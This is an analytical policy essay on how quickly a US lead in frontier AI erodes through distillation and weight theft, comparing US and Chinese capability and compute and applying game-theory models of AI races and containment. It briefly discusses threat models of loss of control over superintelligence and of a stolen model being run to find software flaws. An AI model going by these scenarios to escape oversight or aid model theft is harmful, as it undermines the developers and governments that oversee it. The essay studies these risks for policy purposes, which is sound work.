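Sharing information would make it harder to copy a model by querying it. If one company identifies a reseller's accounts, the others can look for the same reseller. Anthropic already passes technical details to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. ASIS International reports that the White House plans to tell companies about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate.

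The law offers limited help. Export controls can restrict chips and foreign access to some software, but Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of such controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. According to Lawfare, the White House's plans are unlikely to deter Chinese developers. The threat of sanctions might deter a company such as Alibaba, which has a large international business, more than a start-up that sells mostly within China.

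The government can sometimes cut off access altogether. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that foreign military intelligence would use them, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide in response. This stopped anyone from distilling them while they were off, but it also cut off paying customers. By September, Fable was on general sale again, and the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had trained on it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public.

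## How long does a lead last, and how much of it could be spent on slowing down?

Researchers usually measure a lead by comparing models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To express a lead in months, an analyst finds out when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one.

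### Three gaps

The leading American companies are very close in capability. In spring 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The error ranges are more than ten points wide, so the order is uncertain. Opus 4.7 came out six weeks after an OpenAI model with the same score, and Muse Spark two months after an Anthropic model with about the same score. Positions also change quickly. OpenAI went from nearly six months behind the frontier's average trend in September 2024 to more than a month ahead of it that December.

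Open-weight models are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that from January to May 2026 the best ones were on average four months, or eight points, behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI had put the gap at three months in October 2025.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In early 2026 the best open-weight models on Epoch's index were Chinese, so the four-month gap for open-weight models was also roughly the gap for Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports the same figure from Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

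Other estimates are a little longer. In late July, Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Mallaby (*The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*) that China was 18 months behind when ChatGPT came out, and that the gap then shrank to nine months, grew to twelve and had recently fallen to about six. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November. Six months seems a reasonable central estimate for the American lead over China, but it could easily be three months too high or too low.

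### What benchmark scores leave out

Part of the disagreement comes from how people convert scores into time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. An analyst can measure the lag from the leader's model that scored just above the follower's, from the one that scored just below, or from a smooth line fitted through the leader's scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 points, came out in April 2026, five months after the slightly higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after the slightly lower-scoring GPT-5. A straight line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5 Pro gives a lag of nearly six months.

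These methods also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, but someone planning a slowdown needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. These two periods are equal only if both developers progress at the same speed.

Percentages can make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. But scores bunch together as a test becomes too easy. If the leader scores 95% and the follower 92.4%, the follower is 2.7% behind but makes about 50% more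 mistakes. Stanford HAI also mentions growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks.

An average also hides large differences between skills. In July, Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, scored 32.2% in a British and American study of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, against 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government that wants to slow AI because of hacking may therefore have more time than the general index suggests.

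All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. The true gap is the public gap, plus the time the leader keeps its best model in-house, minus the time the follower keeps its own. If the public gap is four months, and the leader waits three months before release while the follower waits one, the true gap is six months. Because Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos, reviewers in the summer compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 instead. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and nobody outside them knows how good those are.

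### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). It came within three points of Fable 5 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at about a fifth of the cost, according to *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026). Mallaby thought K3 was cheap per token but not per completed task, since a weaker model may need more tokens to finish a job.

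The gap has since widened again on the same index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 2026) reports that K3's successor trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, even though it took only 93 days to match an earlier American model. So a follower can match one model within about three months and still be well behind the leaders.

Because K3 was released openly, anyone can now run or modify it, and no later decision by Moonshot, Anthropic or either government will change that. An American slowdown can therefore delay only abilities that go beyond the best open-weight model. Open release also helps Moonshot get around China's shortage of chips, because customers elsewhere supply their own. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services have given Chinese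 models a way to spread.

### A stolen model without enough chips

A thief who stole a frontier model would need few chips to run it. Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters, by the industry estimate mentioned earlier. At one byte per parameter, the model would fit in the memory of 42 chips with 192 gigabytes each, though a practical system would need more chips. Renting 42 chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $4,000 a day. Even a criminal group could afford that, if it could find a cloud provider that didn't vet its customers.

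With one working copy, the thief could use the model to search for software flaws. The thief could also see the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every token, and could train a smaller model on its outputs without fraudulent accounts or usage limits. The smaller model would need fewer chips.

Serving a whole economy or automating a large research programme would take far more compute. Schneider notes that delivering a model to customers at scale takes much more compute than training it. An earlier commentary, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country's compute determines how many it can employ. If two countries had the same model, the one with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies.

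China has far fewer chips than the United States but still has a lot. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite American restrictions. At an assumed two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips, enough to hold nearly 18,000 copies of a model as large as Mythos. Each copy could work on many tasks at once. Chinese companies already use these chips for other things, but the government could reassign some of them for an important purpose. A chip shortage would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but China could still use it for hacking, weapons research or a serious effort to automate AI research.

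### The lead in compute

A country's research lead and its compute lead can change independently. The research lead is the few months discussed above, and a rival can shorten it by copying. The compute lead is the ratio of one country's AI chips to another's, weighted by chip performance. Even if China stole every American model, it would gain no chips, so the compute lead would remain.

Estimates put American compute at about six to twelve times China's. Wang says roughly seven, RAND said roughly ten in 2025, and Schneider says ten or twelve, though he compares the whole rest of the world with China. The figures also depend on whether analysts count smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

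Export controls account for part of this lead. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. On 19 November, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

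Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much future policy could change the ratio. In one scenario, the United States gives Chinese companies access to its chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on smuggling, remote access and sales. The results also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

| American policy | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
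|---|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would make a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 China's own factories might matter as much as American policy. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would push China to build those factories faster. Anthropic, which credits export controls with preserving America's compute lead, wants them tightened. Rhodium Group expects an outcome between the two scenarios, because the American government is unlikely to commit fully to either.

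### Forethought's case for pacing

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest argument that the United States can slow down without too much risk to its national security. Parrack defines pacing much as we did earlier, but adds that companies continue to deploy AI while they hold research back, for example by capping the compute they use for it. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only the risk to national security. He concludes that this risk seems acceptable, because America's real advantage is a multi-year lead in compute rather than a lead of a few months in research.

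His first reason is that pacing might not slow progress much overall. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. This is plausible for a small reduction in speed but harder to believe for a large one, since competitors without such accidents would presumably have kept going at full speed.

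Parrack also thinks that pacing would give companies time to improve their security. He calls the American research lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight through distillation or theft, and accepts that companies aren't currently on track to stop a state. But Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies would need two to three years to reach SL4, much longer than the present research lead. Under Parrack's definition, companies would also keep selling their models during the slowdown, so rivals could keep distilling them.

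The central argument is about compute. Parrack puts America's advantage at about nine to one and a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Having 3.5 times the compute doesn't make research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that it would make research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so we can use square roots to work out what other amounts of compute would do:

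- An American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of the compute it now has for research.
- With twice the counterpart's research compute, it would go about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow.

In either case, the rest of the compute could go to safety, security and customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that we can test in the same way. Their example company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, and they consider capping this at 15%. By the square-root rule, the company's research would fall to about 48% of its former speed. If the company were American, and a Chinese rival with 3.5 times less compute kept using 64% for research, the American company's research would go at about nine-tenths of the rival's speed. So under a fairly severe cap, the American company might lose its advantage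 in speed, but its rival would catch up only slowly. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

Parrack's last argument is that even if China caught up in research, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. He calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, with China's total as 1 unit). If four American companies each matched China's research compute separately, instead of the country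 matching it once, the ratio would fall only to 14.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three Chinese companies of equal size combined their chips, a leading American company's compute advantage would fall from a factor of 3.5 to less than 1.2. The United States could pool its compute too, but that would require government action and more trust between competitors than exists now.

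Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. If the national ratio fell from seven to three, as in Rhodium's most pessimistic scenario, and each company's advantage fell in proportion, from 3.5 to 1.5, the American company could do research only about 1.2 times as fast as its rival. It would then have little speed to give up. According to Rhodium Group, people who favour strict controls conclude that America can safely pace itself only if China slows down too.

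The United States might also lose its research lead by accident. Measurements of the lead differ by several months, so Americans might believe they were four months ahead when an unreleased Chinese model had already caught up. Spare compute would help the United States recover if its companies noticed in time, because they could quickly move chips back to research.

The history of the gap raises another problem for Parrack's argument. American companies have had far more compute for years, yet Chinese companies have not clearly fallen further behind. Perhaps compute mattered less before AI could do much of the research, or perhaps Chinese companies make up for having less of it by learning from American ones. If a Chinese company's own research ran at 1/1.9 of American speed, or about 53%, and it still kept pace, the other 47% would have to come from learning from the leader or from other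 advantages. Both the estimate and this inference are rough, but such learning would affect how long a lead lasts.

### Spending a six-month lead

By the simple formula from the start, a leader at half speed uses up a six-month lead in 12 months if the follower continues at full speed. The lead lasts longer if the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives as one argument for American pacing that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Suppose half the follower's speed comes from learning from the leader. When the leader drops to half speed, that part of the follower's speed also halves, so the follower moves at three quarters of its former speed. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month every month, and the six-month lead lasts 24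 months.

In general, if the leader starts *L* months ahead and goes at a fraction *s* of full speed, and a share *d* of the follower's speed comes from the leader, the lead lasts

*L* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)) months

For a leader at half speed, this gives:

| Lead at the start | Follower learns nothing from the leader | Half the follower's speed comes from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
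| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Any lead, after the weights are stolen | None | None |

The leader delays the next stage of AI by half of each figure, so with a six-month lead the delay is six months in the first case and twelve in the second.

The two-month row applies to an American company that slows down alone, because its nearest competitor is about two months behind. The second column is probably too optimistic for that company, since the competitor could learn from several other developers who hadn't slowed. The later rows apply only if all the leading American companies slow down together.

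The longer a lead lasts, the more time there is for a theft to end it. With a 3% chance of theft each month, the leader would have a 69% chance of going 12 months without a theft and a 48% chance of going 24.

But a follower that catches up has nothing left to learn from the leader, so in the second column it would continue at half speed, the same speed as the leader, and would not overtake it. *America First* argues that the United States could pace AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. If that is true, rivals would eventually catch up with a slow leader but not pass it. The argument fails if Chinese companies can do better original research than they have needed to so far. DeepSeek's work on reasoning models suggests that at least some of them can.

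The model also treats ability as a single quantity, although K3 was much further behind in hacking than it was overall. It assumes that the follower never slows down for reasons of its own, and that each step takes the follower as long as it took the leader, though copying is often faster. It also leaves out compute. A leader that has lost its whole research lead may still be able to run many times more copies of an equally good model than the follower can.

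Above all, it leaves out recursive self-improvement, though it is unclear how soon this will matter. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert in September that the companies had not published strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. The most striking figure he had seen was that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its programming agent every month. Rhodium Group thinks fully automated AI research isn't possible yet but may be near.

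Suppose that any developer whose AI reaches a certain level can then do research three times as fast. A leader that is six months ahead will do what used to be 18 months' worth of research before the follower reaches that level. The leader is still six months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in ability has tripled, which is why some people think a small lead could become decisive.

The same acceleration makes a slowdown at that point much riskier. If the leader holds itself to the old speed after reaching the threshold, it is only six months' worth of work ahead when the follower reaches it too. The follower then gains two months' worth of work on the leader every month and catches up in three months, or nine months after the slowdown began. It then pulls ahead, because its own AI now drives its research and it no longer needs to learn from the leader.

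If the follower steals the leader's model on the first day, it skips those nine months. With 3.5 times less compute, it might manage 1.6 times the old speed instead of three times, which is still faster than the leader is going. The leader has enough chips to get back in front, but using them for that would end the slowdown.

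## Does the risk of leaks make rivals race harder?

Most of the calculations so far have taken the follower's speed as given, but companies and governments choose how fast to go, and the risk of leaks may change their choice. If the losers can soon copy whatever the winner builds, winning is worth less and there is less reason to hurry. But a leak during the race brings the follower closer, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

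### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

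Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

The formulas give these chances of disaster if the maximum capability is 2, so that a team can gain up to twice as much from skill as from dropping all its precautions:

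| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness causes a disaster only if that team wins, and a team with four rivals probably won't win, so it has less reason to be careful. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

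More surprisingly, knowledge also tends to increase the danger. Teams that know nothing choose a moderate level of caution, whereas a team that knows it has a close rival cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that keeping rivals ignorant makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### What a leak does to the leader's caution

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider leaks, but we can add them to the case in which everyone's capability is public. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety level until these two payoffs are equal, which happens at

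*s* = Δ / *e*

or at complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a leak halves the gap, the safety level falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%.

Leaks can also do harm in other ways. If a spy learns only how far a rival has got, the teams move towards the bottom row of the table. A leak that anyone can use may also bring new teams into the race.

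But the prospect of a leak after the race lowers enmity, because losing isn't so bad for a team that can copy the winner's AI. If the gap stays at 0.6 and enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety. If both halve, the safety level is 0.75 again. In this model, leaks therefore make the race safer if they reduce enmity by a larger fraction than they reduce the gap. The race becomes safer if teams generally expect that everyone will soon have the finished technology, but more dangerous if a rival steals a training method halfway through, because the theft narrows the gap.

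A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. A government like that might use its whole lead to get further ahead, in which case a leak would do little harm to safety.

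### Do both sides want to race?

Later researchers mostly simplify the choice to racing or holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, each country prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and races only if it doubts that. An agreement is much easier to keep in a trust dilemma, since neither side wants to cheat while the other complies.

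Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them in two steps. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin with a trust dilemma. The table shows what one country gets in each case:

| Account | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
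| The same, with the dangers of racing included | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, if winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3 partly because a rival could steal the winner's model. In the third row, a country that is sure its rival will hold back no longer gains anything by racing. But racing never does worse than holding back, and does better if the rival races, so a country with any doubts would still race. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the argument that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back.

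Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race could then cause a war or end in loss of control, and that even a winner might lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI. Mutual restraint is therefore worth far more than any other outcome. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back brings 10*p* on average and racing brings 1 + *p*, so a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the country would have to be more than 50% sure. (The table follows their text. Their printed version matches it only if the second player's payoff comes first.)

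These numbers are illustrations, so they can't show which game countries are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, instead calculates how dangerous AI would have to be for a country to do worse by racing alone than if both countries held back. If both hold back, the country gets 0. If it races alone, it gets (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* on average, where *W* is the value of winning safely, *D* is the harm from a disaster and *r* is the chance of disaster. Racing alone is therefore better only if *r* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

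This formula leaves out how bad losing is, because nobody loses if both countries hold back. Hunter Ash, whom the essay answers, thinks restraint would make sense only if the risk were well above 50%, because a country that holds back can't retaliate once its rival has secretly built a working superintelligence. This fear makes trust harder, but it doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the risk is 20%, winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a country needs to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71% sure.

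Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the spread of the technology directly. The country that finishes first gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting what the winner built. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the greater danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

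(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when the left side is smaller than *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 2, the left side is 2.4, so both countries race. If leaks let the loser gain more from the winner's work and *B* rises to 5, the left side falls to 1.5 and mutual restraint becomes stable. Leaks may also help a slower country keep up during the race, which would raise *x* and have the same effect. But the two countries start out equal in this model, so it can't show what happens to a leader that loses its margin.

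If the game is repeated and the countries choose again each round, cooperation is easier when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and neither country expects to finish soon. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach well before anyone is close to winning.

Leaks to third parties could also increase the shared cost *c*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Two governments have more reason to slow development if both fear that terrorists will get hold of a model than if they fear only each other.

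### How fear changes the calculation

Suppose a country values an exclusive lead at 10 and what it gives up to race at 4, and there is a chance *q* that the winner's technology leaks and makes the lead worthless. Its average gain from racing is then 10(1 − *q*) − 4, which is 6 if leaks are impossible, 3 if *q* is 0.3, and 0 if *q* is 0.6. If it cared only about the prize, it would stop racing once it thought a leak more than 60% likely. This is why better security might encourage racing, as the essay mentioned at the start suggested.

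But a leak doesn't necessarily make a lead worthless. If the 10 arrived evenly over ten months and the leak came after six, the winner would still have collected 6. That is more than racing cost, so it would race even if it knew the leak was coming.

Now suppose the country expects its rival to win if it holds back, and would lose 8 if the rival had an exclusive lead. If the rival's technology is equally likely to leak, the expected loss from holding back is 8(1 − *q*). Racing is then better when 18(1 − *q*) is greater than 4, which is true for *q* below about 0.78 instead of 0.6.

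If the rival's technology never leaks, a country that holds back loses the full 8. If it races, it loses at most 4, even if its own secrets are certain to leak, so it always races. Leaks therefore calm a frightened country much less if it doesn't expect to benefit from them too. The United States might worry less about losing to Chinese developers that publish their weights than about losing to a secret government project.

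Katzke and Futerman describe a similar fear. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States waits, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, although it may be risking human extinction.

Theft could reverse that decision. If building also carried a 20% chance that China would steal a working superintelligence, and this were just as bad, the total risk of building would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, and waiting would be safer. But a theft would leave both countries with the technology, which American leaders would probably prefer to China having it alone, so it would take a higher chance of theft to change their minds.

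### Leaks can hurt a lone pause and help a joint one

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower. Each can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. The model includes the gap between the countries and the winner's advantage, so we can use its formulas to separate the two effects of leaks.

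The table shows how much harm a disaster must do before a country pauses, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A clear leader here has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The last two rows assume that leaks halve the winner's advantage.

| Situation | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear leader, winner takes all | 1.4 | 3.6 |
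| Countries level, winner takes all | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Clear leader, half the advantage | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Countries level, half the advantage | 3.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose both governments think a disaster would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. In the first row, a clear leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. If leaks then bring the countries level, they face a trust dilemma, in which neither will pause alone but each will pause if it is sure the other will too.

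Leaks that reduce the winner's advantage without closing the gap lead to a better result. In the third row, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower pauses too. With both kinds of leak, the countries are in a trust dilemma again, but they would agree to pause even if they thought a disaster would be much less harmful.

So leaks that close the gap do the most harm to a leader that wants to pause alone. They may make a joint pause easier, because the follower no longer has to catch up, but only if both governments take the danger seriously. In the second row, both race if they rate the harm from a disaster below 1.6.

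The model leaves out a lot. Each country chooses only once, can't choose a moderate slowdown, and acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that would serve the country better in the long run.

### Do companies and states behave this way?

Companies seem to relax their precautions when rivals are close, and some of the safety frameworks discussed earlier allow for this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many statements in which companies and politicians use foreign competition as an argument against regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Such statements are weaker evidence than the frameworks, because a company that dislikes regulation has reason to exaggerate the threat.

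There is less evidence that leaks discourage racing. Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed makes no sense when a lead disappears within months, but a lasting lead is not the only reason for speed. American companies have kept releasing better models even though they know that rivals distil them. They can earn a lot before a copy appears, and a company that stopped would soon fall behind. At present, leaks probably shrink the leader's lead more than its motivation to race.

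The models fit states less well. Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the winner would take everything would be unlikely to do that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and that researchers still moved freely between companies and countries.

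That could change. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and the American government closed one loophole in its chip controls in November. A Chinese company may also race even if its government doesn't. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment.

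Roussel and colleagues see some movement away from racing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. In their model, this fear makes a pause more attractive. But a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration, so signing is weak evidence that it would give up a chance to win.

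Even if AI developers were clearly racing, we couldn't tell from that alone whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because they would also race in a trust dilemma if they didn't trust each other. To tell the two apart, we would have to see how a rival responds to a believable offer to slow down. Anthropic's conditional position on slowing down fits a trust dilemma, but the company gives up little by taking that position while nobody can verify a slowdown. OpenAI's pause in August wasn't a good test either, because OpenAI was responding to its own accident rather than offering its rivals a deal.

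## Would it be safer if the strongest models stayed locked up?

A developer can lock up a model by guarding its weights, so that nobody can copy it, or by withholding its use, so that outsiders can't send it questions. It can do one without the other. Anthropic guards the weights of all its models but sells access to most of them, though it limited who could use Claude Mythos. People who think a slowdown needs containment mostly worry about the weights, while most objections to containment are about use.

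### Fewer hands and more time

The simplest argument for containment is that some abilities do more harm as more people get them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose spreading a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They want to restrict AI that could help someone engineer a virus or attack a power grid, because an attacker can spread a new pathogen faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for software that gets frequent updates, such as web browsers.

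Containment can also give a leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness in 2024 that a country with a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could defeat its rivals as easily as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. He thought a two-month lead would leave no room for caution, but a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a dangerous moment or move much of its compute to safety research. He also thought Chinese spies could easily get into American AI companies, and expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months unless the companies protected them better.

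Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should protect its results and win the race, though being unable to protect them could also be a reason not to race. He thought an arms-control treaty would be unstable, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent advantage. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s were less vulnerable to cheating, since each side kept thousands of weapons and neither could gain much by secretly building more. In his plan, the United States would wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

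His case for more security is strong, but his case for winning depends on a longer lead than the United States has. The central estimate of the American lead over China is six months, which is much closer to his two-month example than to his two-year one. Better security would stop some leaks, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from doing their own research. If the lead stays around six months, his strategy keeps most of the dangers of a race and provides little of the time for safety that was meant to justify it.

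### What everyone else loses

Aschenbrenner also explains how superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent, since an army of obedient robots would never rebel. He has China in mind, but this could happen wherever a few people control the only powerful model. Guarding the weights and withholding use both add to this danger, because they leave everyone else with weaker tools. Courts, legislatures and outside inspectors might restrain those in control, but only if they know what the model can do.

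Keeping the strongest models locked up also makes other countries dependent on those that control them. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to develop and run frontier models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Few other countries could afford to train such models, so *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that they negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States may push its allies towards Chinese models if it withholds its own.

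Outsiders can't find faults in a model they can't use. *Model access for third parties*, written during the Mythos restrictions, says it is more likely than not that companies won't widely deploy AI that outperforms human researchers until they have built superintelligence. In that case, independent researchers would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell them about the most dangerous stage of AI development.

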